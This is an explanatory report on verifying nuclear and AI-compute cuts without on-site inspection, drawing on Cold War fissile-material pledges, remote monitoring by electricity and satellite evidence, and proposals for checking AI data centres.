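# Verifying cuts in fissile material and AI training compute without on-site inspection

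## What does it mean to verify a cut without sending inspectors?

Each party to an arms control agreement needs some way to judge whether the others are complying. The most direct way is to send inspectors. The Soviet Union refused to admit them for much of the Cold War, so it and the United States checked their first nuclear arms agreements from outside, using satellites, radars, radio receivers and whatever the other side agreed to report. Anyone who wants states to limit the computing power used to train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models now faces a similar difficulty, because most of that computing power is in data centres owned by private companies, which have their own reasons for keeping foreign officials out.

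Suppose a rival government says it has cut its output of bomb-grade uranium by a fifth but won't let anyone visit the plant. The other side can photograph the site from orbit, sample the air downwind and ask for figures. Whether that is enough to verify the cut depends on exactly what the rival has cut and whether it has other plants.

### Monitoring and verification

Verification means judging whether a party is keeping a commitment, based on any reports and on the observations collected through monitoring. *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, a 2011 report by the US Congressional Research Service, treats monitoring as one part of a longer process that starts with wording the treaty and ends with settling disputes. It describes a government's decision about compliance as essentially political.

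A dispute over a Soviet radar shows why it matters to distinguish between observing an activity and judging whether it violates a treaty. The *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972), or ABM Treaty, allowed new early-warning radars only on the periphery of a country's territory, facing outward. In the early 1980s, the United States detected one under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control* (Podvig and Woolf, 2019) recounts that the Soviet Union said the radar was for tracking objects in space, which the treaty permitted, and proposed a definition of "periphery" that would have covered the site. It later admitted the violation. Monitoring had succeeded by 1983, when the United States raised the matter, but the two sides argued over what the observation meant well after that. No third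 party could settle the dispute, because the US–Soviet treaties left each side to reach its own verdict and provided only a commission for discussion.

### The tools

National technical means are the remote collection systems a state runs itself to check on other states, such as photographic satellites or receivers that pick up radio signals from missile tests. A state needs no permission to run them from outside another's borders, and would run them for ordinary intelligence purposes even without a treaty. The treaties that depend on them never define the term. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) pointed out that the same treaties define "new types" of missile in great detail, and thought the omission was bound to cause friction.

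Non-interference is a promise not to obstruct the other side's national technical means. In the ABM Treaty, each party agreed not to interfere with them or use deliberate concealment against them. The ban on concealment did not require either side to change its existing construction or assembly practices, so a factory that had always assembled missiles indoors could presumably continue to do so. Chips in data centres are also indoors, and a promise in these words would leave them as hard to count as before.

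Cooperative technical means are steps the watched party takes to make remote observation easier. Under START, the 1991 treaty on long-range nuclear forces, each side had to display certain missiles for a time so that the other's satellites could photograph them.

Reciprocal reporting means that the parties tell each other, on agreed terms, what they hold, produce or have cut. It can be very loose, as in 1964, when Washington and Moscow each announced a cut in fissile material production, or detailed and frequent, as under New START, which entered into force in 2011. That treaty gave every long-range missile and heavy bomber a unique identifier, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington policy group, and the two sides exchanged more than 1,700 notifications in its first eleven months.

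On-site inspection is a visit by foreign or international inspectors to a facility. In those same eleven months, the United States carried out 16 inspections in Russia, and Russia carried out 17 in the United States. Some arrangements fall between on-site inspection and none at all. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, for example, each side kept a permanent watch at the gates of one of the other's missile plants. The German Federal Foreign Office's *Toward Nuclear Disarmament* (2021) says this kind of perimeter monitoring treats the plant as a black box, because the monitors look only at what enters and leaves.

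### Why states refuse inspectors

Governments that object to inspectors mostly worry about what else the inspectors would see. Checking a treaty limit requires a narrow set of facts, as the Congressional Research Service observes, but intelligence services are interested in much more. An official counting missiles also learns how the base works. This worry persisted after the Soviet Union collapsed. During the American debate over New START, some critics asked whether the treaty would reveal too much to Russia.

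Companies also have secrets to protect. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes how American drug makers campaigned in the 1990s against adding verification rules to the treaty that bans biological weapons, because they feared their trade secrets would leak. AI developers have at least as much to lose, because a trained model is a file and anyone who copies the file has the model. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) therefore require any scheme to protect models, data and code from theft.

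When states refuse inspectors, they usually have to settle for a narrower agreement. The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 left out underground nuclear tests, partly because Washington and Moscow could not agree on how many inspections a ban on them would need. Refusing inspectors may limit an AI agreement even more, because so much of the technology that could replace them does not exist yet. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, remain hopeful about verification largely because physical access to data centres can often substitute for the missing tools, but that access requires inspectors. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would keep inspectors, with continuous on-site checks on how declared sites use their chips, though it allows less physical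 access at the most sensitive sites.

### Uranium, plutonium and AI chips

Fissile material here means highly enriched uranium or separated plutonium, the materials that make nuclear explosions possible.

Natural uranium is almost entirely uranium-238. About 0.7 per cent is uranium-235, the isotope (a variant of the element with a different atomic weight) that bomb-makers want. Enrichment raises that share. The two isotopes are chemically identical, so a plant has to separate them by weight. *Nuclear Weapons 101*, from Columbia University's K=1 Project, describes the usual method, in which operators turn the uranium into a gas and spin it very fast in a centrifuge. The heavier uranium-238 moves towards the wall and the lighter uranium-235 towards the middle. Each centrifuge separates the isotopes only slightly, so the gas has to pass through a great many of them. Uranium counts as highly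 enriched from 20 per cent uranium-235 upwards, and weapons designers generally want around 90 per cent.

The National Research Council's *Monitoring Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear-Explosive Materials* (2005) describes a hypothetical plant that turns every 1,000 kilograms of natural uranium into 4 kilograms of uranium enriched to 90 per cent and 996 kilograms of leftover "depleted" uranium. The enriched uranium contains 3.6 kilograms of uranium-235, about half of the 7.1 kilograms in the natural uranium. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programmes, defines a "significant quantity" of highly enriched uranium as 25 kilograms of uranium-235, roughly the amount with which it can no longer rule out a bomb (IAEA, *Safeguards Glossary*, 2022). The plant would need about seven tonnes of natural uranium to produce that much.

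Plutonium hardly exists in nature. Inside a reactor, an atom of uranium-238 can capture a neutron and, after two radioactive decays, become plutonium-239. The spent fuel contains this plutonium mixed with intensely radioactive by-products. Workers at a reprocessing plant dissolve the fuel rods in nitric acid and separate the plutonium chemically, as the Carnegie Endowment's *A Plutonium Primer* (2004) explains. The IAEA's significant quantity for plutonium is 8 kilograms.

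An AI chip is a processor that does huge numbers of simple multiplications and additions in parallel. Companies connect thousands of these chips with fast networks so that they can work on a single job, and the connected group is called a cluster. A training run is the job that produces a model, which is a very long list of numbers. During the run, the cluster feeds data to the model, measures how wrong its outputs are and adjusts the numbers slightly, over and over. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations the run takes. Baker and colleagues define "large-scale" use as thousands of AI chips working for several months.

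When a training run ends, the chips are free for another job, such as a new training run or answering customers' questions. In this respect a chip is much more like a centrifuge than a lump of uranium, because it is a machine that makes something and can then be used again.

### What exactly has the rival cut?

A promised cut can apply to a stock, production capacity, the rate of production, or use. These are easy to confuse, and the evidence available from outside is quite different for each.

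A stock is what a state holds on a given date, and cutting production does not reduce it. If a state has 100 tonnes of highly enriched uranium and cuts its annual production from 5 tonnes to 4, it will have 104 tonnes a year later instead of 105. Stocks are also the hardest of the four to observe remotely, at least for fissile material. The National Research Council notes that a building the size of a house could hold enough for hundreds of weapons, that the material needs little or no maintenance, and that its radiation, even unshielded, is detectable only within about 100 metres.

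Capacity is the most that a state could produce with everything running. It depends on reactors, reprocessing plants and centrifuge halls or, for AI, on chips and the buildings and power supplies that serve them. Satellites can monitor much of this because it is large and slow to build, but centrifuge plants are harder to monitor this way. A cut in capacity may also leave production unchanged. A plant running at half its capacity can scrap a third of its machines and still produce as much as before.

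The rate of production is output per month or per year, and the evidence for it comes from side effects of production, such as heat, electricity demand and gases in the air. Satellite images can show whether a plutonium production reactor or a gaseous diffusion plant (an older kind of enrichment plant that uses a great deal of electricity) is operating, and very roughly at what level. Monitoring has to continue because an idle plant can be running again a month later.

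Use is what a state does with what it has. Enriched uranium can go into power stations or warheads, and a cluster can train a new model or serve an old one. From outside, a permitted and a forbidden use may look the same. The IAEA's example of misuse is an operator who puts undeclared uranium into an inspected reactor, leaves it there until some of it has turned into plutonium, and takes it out. The building, the fuel deliveries and the cooling towers need not change much. Misuse is probably even harder to see from outside in computing. Of the six main methods that Baker and colleagues propose for checking what AI chips are doing, three depend on hardware inside the chips or next to them and three on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence work. They include satellite images only as a less robust supplement.

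### Correct and complete

A state that declares its holdings can mislead by giving false figures for the sites it lists or by leaving a site off the list. Checking the figures tests the declaration's correctness, and looking for missing sites tests its completeness.

For two decades, IAEA inspectors had concentrated on declared material at declared facilities. In 1991 the agency found that Iraq had been running a hidden weapons programme elsewhere, and it began strengthening its system to check whether states' declarations were complete as well as correct. The National Research Council similarly concluded that, with access, existing tools can confirm declared stocks at declared sites with high confidence, and that undeclared stocks and plants are the largest challenge.

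Research on AI agreements is also split between monitoring known sites and finding hidden ones. One proposal, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), would record a digital fingerprint of all traffic entering and leaving a data centre, so that the operator could later show that its declared jobs account for that traffic. If it works, it would catch undeclared jobs in a known data centre, but it would not find unknown ones, a problem the paper puts outside its scope. For hidden sites, *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compared eight sets of proposals and found that six included satellite surveillance and five included monitoring power consumption. The proposals overlap heavily, but listing a measure does not show that it would find anything. Researchers have begun to test particular hiding places, including the sea bed in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose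 a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026).

A declaration is useful even when nobody can check all of it. If a state submits what it says is a complete list of its plutonium containers, the discovery of an unlisted container is evidence of a violation in itself, unless the state can promptly explain it. If the state had declared nothing, the same discovery would prove very little.

### Missed violations and false alarms

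The Congressional Research Service writes, "No treaty is '100% verifiable'", and how much doubt a state can accept depends on how much a cheater would gain from a hidden violation. Two quantities help describe this doubt. Detection probability is the chance that monitoring will detect a real violation, and the false alarm rate is the chance that it will signal a violation when there is none.

The IAEA calculates the probability of detection by multiplying the chance of looking in the right place by the chance of recognising what is there. If a satellite has a 50 per cent chance of photographing a hidden plant during construction, and an analyst has an 80 per cent chance of recognising it in the picture, the detection probability is 40 per cent. Better cameras improve only the chance of recognition. The agency generally sets a low limit on false alarms in its accounting tests, such as 1 per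 cent, because somebody has to investigate each one. With any given sensor, lowering the threshold for suspicion increases both the chance of detecting a violation and the chance of a false alarm.

Even a 1 per cent false alarm rate is a problem when a search covers many buildings. If one of a country's 1,000 large industrial buildings hides a forbidden plant, a method with that false alarm rate and a 90 per cent chance of detecting the plant will flag about ten ordinary buildings and, most likely, the one with the plant. Inspectors could visit all eleven in a few weeks. Without them, the accusing state would have only photographs of eleven suspicious buildings, and its rival would deny that any of them held a plant.

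## What happened when states cut nuclear arms and materials by parallel announcement?

Governments can avoid disputes over compliance by announcing cuts at about the same time without signing an agreement, so that neither has to prove anything. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain did this with fissile material on 20 April 1964. Three days later President Lyndon Johnson, in *The President's News Conference* (1964), called it "the policy of restraint by mutual example". Washington and Moscow used the method again in 1991 and 1992, for thousands of short-range nuclear weapons. Historians have since learned enough about Soviet plants to test some of the promises, but far from all.

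### The messages of 1964

About a year earlier, in 1963, American officials had suggested during private talks about foreign troops in Germany that the United States and the Soviet Union act in parallel instead of negotiating a formal agreement. Soon after Johnson took office that November, the Soviet Union announced a cut in its military budget, and he announced a cut in the American one.

On 8 January 1964 President Lyndon Johnson said he was cutting uranium enrichment by 25 per cent and shutting down four plutonium reactors. Two weeks later, in his *Statement by the President on the Reopening of the Geneva Disarmament Conference* (1964), he offered to close more if Moscow did the same, "plant by plant, with inspection on both sides".

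The inspection he had in mind was very light. Glenn Seaborg, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran American production, described a White House meeting that month in a journal entry reproduced in the Office of the Historian's *Notes of Meeting*. Three of the four reactors were at Hanford, Washington, and the fourth was at Savannah River, South Carolina. The Savannah River reactor was essentially the same as four others that would keep running, so a visitor who saw inside it would also learn how those worked. The secretaries of state and defence asked whether an inspector could just stand in the doorway to see whether anyone was operating the reactor, or else monitor the electricity going in. Seaborg had no objection. He added that the United States might want to restart the reactors one day, and those present agreed that the president's wording allowed for it.

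Johnson then put the idea to the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. According to the Office of the Historian's *Arms Control and Disarmament*, an early draft of his message included a request for "appropriate inspection of some of the closed facilities", but the version he sent was less direct. Khrushchev ignored the point in his reply, which arrived on 2 March. When an American diplomat remarked on this, the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, said that he had no instructions but that traditional Soviet policy was "no inspection without actual disarmament".

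After that, the two governments seem to have stopped discussing inspection in this exchange. On 9 March Johnson proposed a joint announcement of cuts, and his advisers grew worried as weeks passed without an answer. The Soviet reply came on 17 April and crossed with another message from Johnson, saying he now planned to speak on 20 April and asking whether he could mention parallel Soviet action.

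In *Oral Message From Chairman Khrushchev to President Johnson*, Khrushchev agreed to make a declaration on the same day as Johnson, but said that the Soviet Union would set its own amount, based on what all the NATO countries together were producing. He complained that he knew nothing of France's plans and that the British prime minister, Alec Douglas-Home, had joined only "in general form", without saying what Britain would do. For these reasons, he wrote, he could not yet fix a figure for uranium-235. He did promise to limit plutonium production by halting construction of two large new reactors.

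Johnson made his announcement at a lunch for newspaper executives in New York. The Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* quotes him ordering a further cut in enriched uranium over four years and saying that, "when added to previous reductions", the total decrease would be 20 per cent for plutonium and 40 per cent for enriched uranium.

The words about previous reductions are easy to miss. Suppose that enriched uranium production started at 100 units a year, and that Johnson measured both the January cut and the 40 per cent total from that level. The January cut took production to 75 and the total cut would take it to 60, so the new step was only 15 units. An internal history by the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, which prepared American negotiating positions, later called the 20 and 40 per cent "further" reductions, which would take enriched uranium production down to 45. If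 American officials could misread their own president's figures by that much, Soviet analysts presumably could too.

### Why both governments could do it

Johnson told reporters that he was cutting "unneeded nuclear materials", and they probably were unneeded. Burr, in *We can't go on the way we are* (2010), a collection of declassified documents with commentary, notes that by 1960 American plants produced enough fissile material for more than 7,000 weapons a year, up from about 140 a decade earlier. That same year the secretary of state put the American stockpile at ten times the size of the Soviet one.

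The Soviet Union was behind and wanted to catch up, so it kept rejecting the American proposal for a treaty to end all production for weapons. One of its ambassadors asked why Moscow should accept such a treaty when the Americans had been producing for five years longer. Parallel announcements avoided this problem because each side could choose a cut that suited it. Khrushchev's plutonium promise, for example, did not affect any reactor that was already running.

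It also required no inspectors, whereas a treaty would have needed many. A 1960 joint study by the State and Defense Departments estimated that monitoring the enrichment plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, would take nearly 370 people, and that even they could establish only a reasonable suspicion if someone diverted 0.5 per cent of its output. The study cited an estimate that a worldwide system would need 13,000 people. Moscow might have tolerated some inspectors, since it had offered in the disarmament talks to let them visit declared plants, but it would not let anyone search for undeclared ones.

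Finally, there was no treaty to negotiate or to put to a vote in the US Senate. Johnson said that the announcements were not an "international agreement or contract of any sort", and he explained them to the leaders of both parties over breakfast. Khrushchev was careful to say in his message that the cuts were not disarmament, and Johnson did the same in New York, according to Realtime1960s' *LBJ addresses AP luncheon in New York*, a retelling of the day's press reports. This was convenient, because if Soviet policy was to allow no inspection without actual disarmament, a cut that fell short of disarmament did not raise the question of inspection.

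### Did they keep their promises?

The United States made the cuts it had announced and then went further. In *Letter From the Chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission (Seaborg)*, Seaborg told President Johnson in 1968 that the commission had shut down seven of its fourteen plutonium reactors and reduced uranium-235 production by two-thirds. Reactors differ in size, so closing half of them may not have halved plutonium output, but the cut was very likely more than 20 per cent. Seaborg was arguing against a complete halt and had a reason to stress how much his commission had already done, but he was writing confidentially to a president who could check the figures. The United States also put one of its closed reactors under IAEA inspection to set an example, which the Soviet Union did not follow.

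The Soviet plutonium promise is harder to judge. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency thought it "doubtful" that Moscow had stopped building the two reactors, though its summary gives no evidence. Podvig's *History of Highly Enriched Uranium Production in Russia* (2011) is the best available check. It lists the Soviet Union's production reactors, including twelve graphite reactors for making plutonium. The last of the three at Zheleznogorsk dates from 1964, and the last of the five at Seversk from 1965, so work on at least one reactor seems to have continued after the pledge.

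The list of reactors that ran can't show whether Khrushchev kept his promise, because his message did not name the two reactors. He may have meant one or both of the last ones to open, in which case he broke his word. Or he may have meant two others that the Soviet Union never finished, which would not appear on the list. The list shows no new graphite reactor for plutonium after 1965, as one would expect if he kept the promise or if the Soviet Union had decided that twelve were enough. Podvig estimates that one of the later reactors made about 500 kilograms of weapon-grade plutonium a year. Two more of them would have added about a tonne a year, or 125 of the IAEA's 8-kilogram significant quantities.

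Moscow's record on uranium looks worse. The effort spent enriching uranium is measured in separative work units (SWU). Podvig's estimates for the four Soviet enrichment plants add up to between 4.4 and 6.4 million SWU a year at the time of the pledge, depending on how much of the newest plant was already running, and about 13 million by 1971. Soviet engineers started the first centrifuges at one of these plants, Zelenogorsk, in June 1964, two months after Khrushchev's announcement.

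These figures are for capacity, and a plant can run below capacity or make low-enriched fuel for power stations. But the Soviet Union had very little civilian demand for enrichment in the 1960s. The large power reactors on Podvig's list that used enriched fuel began operating in 1972 or later, and exports also began in the 1970s. The two earlier reactors needed about a million SWU over their lifetimes. Submarine fuel used some of the remaining capacity. Unless much of the new machinery stood idle, most of it was probably enriching uranium for weapons, and production is unlikely to have stayed below its 1964 level for long.

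Podvig does not estimate output year by year, so nobody can tell from this history whether Soviet production of highly enriched uranium fell after April 1964, or by how much. It is also unclear which reactors Khrushchev meant, or what Britain actually changed.

American intelligence could not have settled these questions at the time. In 1968 the Joint Chiefs of Staff told the defence secretary that the United States would detect any secret plants big enough to matter but could not accurately determine the "type and rate of production" (Office of the Historian, *Memorandum From the Joint Chiefs of Staff to Secretary of Defense Clifford*). *Soviet Nuclear Program* (2023) describes a Top Secret American paper from 1969 that still treated Soviet work on centrifuges as speculative. By then the Soviet Union had been running large centrifuge plants for about five years.

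### The halt announced in 1989

On 25 October 1989 a Soviet diplomat told the United Nations General Assembly that his country was ceasing production of highly enriched uranium. According to Podvig, it had already stopped in 1988. By then it had made about 1,250 tonnes of weapon-grade uranium, plus or minus 120 tonnes. As the Soviet and then Russian arsenal shrank, old warheads became a huge source of spare material. Production had apparently not resumed by 2011, when Podvig was writing.

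This seems to be the clearest case of the Soviet Union keeping a promise about production, and it had already done what it promised before it made the announcement. Similarly, the United States stopped making plutonium in 1988, mainly for environmental reasons, four years before President George H. W. Bush announced that it would no longer produce fissile material for weapons.

Even a complete halt was difficult to see from outside, because the enrichment plants kept making low-enriched fuel for power stations. Their operators were also installing better centrifuges at the time. The capacity of the largest plant, at Novouralsk, rose from 9.5 million SWU a year in 1979 to about 11.9 million in 1993. Satellite photographs would have shown busy, modernising plants both before and after the halt. To detect the halt, an analyst would have needed to know how far the uranium inside was enriched.

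### The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives

The most ambitious parallel announcements came as the Soviet Union was falling apart. After the failed coup in Moscow in August 1991, American officials worried about who would control the thousands of Soviet tactical nuclear weapons, short-range weapons meant for battlefields and naval combat. No treaty covered them, and negotiating one would have taken years.

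On 27 September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would bring home and destroy all its nuclear artillery shells and warheads for short-range land-based missiles. It would also take tactical nuclear weapons off its surface ships and attack submarines. He asked the Soviet Union to take similar steps. Mikhail Gorbachev did so eight days later, promising to eliminate nuclear artillery shells, nuclear mines and the warheads of short-range missiles, and to remove tactical weapons from ships. In January 1992 Boris Yeltsin, now president of Russia, repeated the main commitments and specified that Russia would eliminate a third of its sea-based tactical weapons, half its nuclear warheads for anti-aircraft missiles and half its air-launched tactical weapons. These pledges became known as the Presidential Nuclear Initiatives. None provided for inspection or required either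 side to exchange data.

The first results came quickly. In July 1992 Bush said that the United States had finished withdrawing its ground-launched and sea-based tactical weapons. By then Russia had brought the Soviet tactical warheads in the other republics back to its own territory, which dealt with the most urgent worry.

At a conference of parties to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2000, Russia reported that it had destroyed the promised third of its sea-based nuclear warheads and half of its anti-aircraft warheads and bombs, and that it had nearly finished destroying its artillery shells, mines and missile warheads. It gave proportions but no totals. In October 2004 Stephen Rademaker, an American assistant secretary of state, said there was considerable concern that Russia had not entirely fulfilled its commitments. The Russian foreign ministry replied that the initiatives were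 goodwill gestures that created no obligations, and that it had carried out nearly all of them anyway.

Neither government could prove its case to the other. Russia had never published the number of tactical warheads it inherited, and outside estimates differed by thousands. Even if an intelligence agency had learned that Russia had 3,000 warheads left of a type it had promised to halve, it could not have told whether Russia had kept the promise. Russia would have kept it if it had started with 6,000, but would have cut 1,000 too few if it had started with 4,000.

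### What made a pledge checkable

The easiest promises to check were about particular places. A reactor at Hanford was either running or not, and other governments knew where Hanford was. If Khrushchev had named the sites of the two reactors he promised to stop building, American photographic satellites could have looked there for cranes and new concrete. He would have given up some secrecy, but much less than by admitting inspectors. Because he didn't name them, an American analyst who found a reactor under construction in Siberia in 1965 could not have shown that it was one of the two.

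Johnson gave percentages, but American production totals were secret, so a cut of 40 per cent meant little to anyone who didn't already know them. A promise to cut training compute by a fifth would mean just as little if the government didn't say how much its companies had been using. Spreading the American cut over four years made it even harder to check, since a critic who saw no change in the second year could be told to wait for the fourth.

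Promises to go down to zero are better in this respect because a single counterexample disproves them. If the United States says it has no nuclear weapons on its surface ships, finding one warhead on one ship would prove otherwise, and nobody needs to know how many there were in 1991. But finding that warhead from a distance is very hard. The Soviet uranium halt was also a promise of zero, but the forbidden activity looked like the permitted one and took place in the same buildings. Satellites can best confirm a promise of zero when it involves closing a plant altogether.

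Khrushchev's uranium pledge had none of these features. He named no plant and gave no amount, and he reserved the right to determine the amount based on other countries' production. It is hard to think of any Soviet action that would clearly have broken the pledge.

### Useful restraint, or cuts each side wanted anyway?

The argument for parallel announcements is that they produced results while formal talks were stuck. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency listed the 1964 announcements as the only immediate success of Johnson's programme for halting the arms race, as Moscow had rejected the alternatives that involved inspection. Each side gave up little and did not have to trust the other. Khrushchev wrote that the announcements might lead to more, and in the same message he suggested handling foreign troops in Germany the same way. The 1991 exchange is a better example because it removed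 whole classes of weapons from ships and forward bases within months. A government that had insisted on inspection first might well have missed the chance.

Most of the cuts that governments can be shown to have made were ones they already wanted. In 1963, months before the two governments exchanged any messages about cuts, Khrushchev told an American envoy that the Soviet Union might soon stop producing fissile material, and the envoy replied that American production might fall too. Johnson's government was cutting a surplus, and by 1968 it had cut much more than it promised without knowing what the Soviet Union had done, which suggests that Soviet compliance made little difference to it. When the Soviet Union announced a halt in 1989, production had already ended.

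The second reading fits the production cuts better, I think the Soviet uranium record shows.

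## How well could outsiders measure fissile material production from a distance?

Even if Khrushchev had put a figure on his uranium pledge in 1964, American analysts would have needed a way to measure Soviet production from outside. Their two main kinds of evidence were the enormous amounts of electricity used to enrich uranium and krypton-85, a radioactive gas that plutonium separation released and aircraft could collect. Either could show that a plant was running, but working out how many kilograms it was making was much harder.

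### From electricity to uranium

The uranium method has four steps. An analyst has to find the plant, estimate its electricity supply, convert the electricity into separative work, and convert the separative work into kilograms of highly enriched uranium (HEU). The last two steps amount to one formula:

HEU = E / (e × s)

E is the plant's electricity use in kilowatt-hours (kWh), e is the number of kWh needed per separative work unit (SWU), and s is the number of SWU needed per kilogram of HEU.

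The value of e depends mainly on the technology. In a gaseous diffusion plant, compressors push uranium gas through a long series of porous barriers, and lighter molecules pass through slightly more easily. A French educational page, laradioactivite's *The first enrichment process, a large consumer of electricity*, gives 2,500 kWh per SWU for diffusion and 50 for centrifuges. At the diffusion rate, France's plant, with a capacity of 10.8 million SWU a year, would have needed about 3.1 gigawatts, which fits the page's statement that it used the output of three to four nuclear reactors.

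The value of s depends on how much uranium-235 the plant leaves in its depleted uranium, or "tails". Each stream of uranium has a value per kilogram of V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x / (1 − x)), where x is the share of uranium-235. The separative work is the total value of the product and tails minus that of the feed. Podvig assumes that Soviet plants used feed with 0.667 per cent uranium-235 and left 0.265 per cent in the tails. A kilogram of 90 per cent uranium then takes about 223 kilograms of feed and leaves 222 kilograms of tails, so the separative work is 1.8 + 1,310.9 − 1,102.0, or about 211 SWU. A wrong guess about the tails would change s only modestly, to 216 if they contained 0.25 per cent uranium-235 or 200 if they contained 0.3 per cent.

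Suppose that a diffusion plant draws one gigawatt for a year, which is 8.76 billion kWh. Dividing by 2,500 gives 3.5 million SWU, and dividing again by 211 gives about 16,600 kilograms of HEU. That is roughly 600 of the IAEA's significant quantities. With centrifuges, the same electricity would go fifty times as far:

| | Gaseous diffusion | Centrifuges |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity per SWU | 2,500 kWh | 50 kWh |
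| SWU from one gigawatt-year | 3.5 million | 175 million |
| HEU from one gigawatt-year | 16.6 tonnes | 830 tonnes |
| Average power needed to make 25 kg of HEU a year | 1.5 megawatts | 30 kilowatts |

Centrifuge plants need little electricity, which is what matters for monitoring. With 20 megawatts, a plant could make 16.6 tonnes of fissile material a year. No existing centrifuge plant could use a gigawatt. World Nuclear Association's *Uranium Enrichment* puts the whole world's capacity in 2022 at 61.5 million separative work units (SWU) a year, which centrifuges could supply with about 350 megawatts.

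The bottom row of the table is the most worrying. Centrifuges making 25 kilograms of weapon-grade uranium a year would need 30 kilowatts, about the average demand of 25 American homes, and nobody could pick that out of a national power grid. *Using Commercial Imaging Satellites to Detect the Operation of Plutonium-Production Reactors* (Zhang and von Hippel, 2000) also gives a figure of about 1.5 megawatts for a diffusion plant with the same output.

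### Finding the plant

The first step, finding the site, often depended on people who had been inside the country. In *Mission to Birch Woods*, Lowenhaupt describes how the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), where he was an analyst, looked for a suspected atomic site near Tomsk, Siberia, in 1957. The best photographs from the agency's U-2 spy plane covered a strip only five miles wide. Tomsk was at the limit of the plane's range, so the pilot could not fly around searching.

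Lowenhaupt had three interview reports and a fur hat. The most useful report came from a German prisoner of war who had worked as a tailor near Tomsk in 1949. He had seen about 12,000 prisoners arrive to work in a fenced area, and his Russian supervisor had told him it would be an atomic plant. The hat came from an ethnic German who had recently lived in Tomsk. Laboratories found slightly enriched uranium on the outside of the hat, at 50 parts per billion. They found no uranium-236, an isotope that forms in reactors and nuclear explosions, so the uranium probably came from an enrichment plant. Lowenhaupt centred the target on the tailor's fenced area.

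A U-2 photographed the site on 21 August 1957, and the tailor turned out to be right. The pictures showed a complex of about 40 square miles with reactors, four working diffusion buildings and a fifth under construction. But they could not show how long each building had been running, which an analyst needs to estimate total production. The CIA learned much of this the following spring from a defector who had worked there as a soldier.

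The Soviet Union tried to hide its fissile material plants from the start. Bukharin's *The Cold War Atomic Intelligence Game, 1945–70* quotes a 1945 letter in which Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the Soviet atomic project, asked to move the first plutonium complex to a lake. Lake water would remove the need for cooling towers, which would have given off clouds of steam, especially in winter. He also thought that spy planes would have trouble using the lake as a landmark because the area had many similarly shaped lakes. However, cooling the plant this way produced warm water, which later satellites with heat sensors could detect.

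The Soviet Union tried to hide its large plants, but by 1965 American intelligence had correctly identified every Soviet centre for producing fissile material, according to Bukharin.

### The photograph of the Sverdlovsk control room

In August 1958 Charles Reeves, a CIA engineer who had once controlled the flow of electricity around Boston, found a picture in the Soviet illustrated magazine *Ogonëk* of the Sverdlovsk office from which engineers ran the Urals power grid. Lowenhaupt recalls in *The Decryption of a Picture* that a diagram on the wall behind the engineers showed the region's main power stations, substations and transmission lines. Censors had taped over the names and meters, and somebody had cropped the picture. Reeves didn't know what the symbols meant, and at first he doubted that anyone could read the diagram.

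His first clue was a long board in the lower left corner. Its transmission lines had the same unusual arrangement as those in a diagram of the Kama hydroelectric station he had seen in a Soviet trade journal. The Soviet press had reported two lines from Kama to a substation serving Sverdlovsk, so he could follow them across the picture and identify the substation. Two other boards had what looked like symbols for five and eight generators. A British delegation had visited two power stations in the Urals in 1957 and found five generators at one and eight at the other.

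Reeves used the length of a power line to trace the electricity supply to the enrichment plant at Verkh Neyvinsk, north of Sverdlovsk. A Soviet book on forty years of electricity in the Urals listed a 102-mile line from Nizhnyaya Tura "to Sverdlovsk". Reeves measured 102 miles along the railway and reached Verkh Neyvinsk instead. A photograph from a reconnaissance balloon then showed that the line bypassed the nearest large industrial town, so the power station at Nizhnyaya Tura existed to supply atomic plants.

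Reeves later said he had used 103 references from Soviet newspapers and technical journals, about 25 local photographs, and reports from delegations and returned prisoners. In April 1959 he estimated the power supply to Verkh Neyvinsk at 1,000 megawatts, plus or minus 15 per cent. He also estimated 150 megawatts, plus or minus 30 per cent, for the plutonium reactor at Kyshtym. U-2 photographs of the substations at Verkh Neyvinsk that July showed that his figure for the site was only about 10 per cent too high.

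### Plant efficiency and the missed centrifuges

Reeves's figure is one gigawatt, the same as in the worked example. With his 10 per cent error corrected, the formula gives about 15 tonnes of HEU a year. But Podvig's much later history puts the capacity of the plant, which Russians call Novouralsk, at 0.9 million SWU a year at the end of 1957, enough for only 4.3 tonnes. If Reeves's corrected figure and Podvig's are both right, the plant used nearly 9,000 kWh per SWU, more than three times the French figure.

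This comparison is rough because engineers were upgrading the plant at the time and some of the electricity may have gone to other users. It still suggests that e was a much larger source of error than E. An analyst who estimated the electricity to within 10 per cent but assumed French efficiency could overestimate the uranium by a factor of three or more.

Bukharin reports that by 1965 American analysts had reasonably accurate figures for the power going into the Soviet diffusion plants, from overhead photographs and studies of the grid, but were very uncertain about the plants' efficiency and therefore about their output. Soviet engineers had designed their own equipment from scratch, so American experience was a poor guide. Analysts would have needed details of the barriers and compressors inside the plants to estimate output more accurately.

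An earlier American estimate was probably too high. According to the summary in Nonproarchive's *The Soviet Nuclear Program* (2023), it said the Soviet Union had made the equivalent of 76 tonnes of weapon-grade uranium by mid-1961 and would reach about 285 tonnes by mid-1966. Making the extra 209 tonnes over those five years would have taken about 8.8 million SWU a year, but Podvig's figures for the four Soviet plants in 1964 add up to at most 6.4 million. The estimate was partly a forecast, so American analysts may have expected the Soviet Union to build more new plants than it did.

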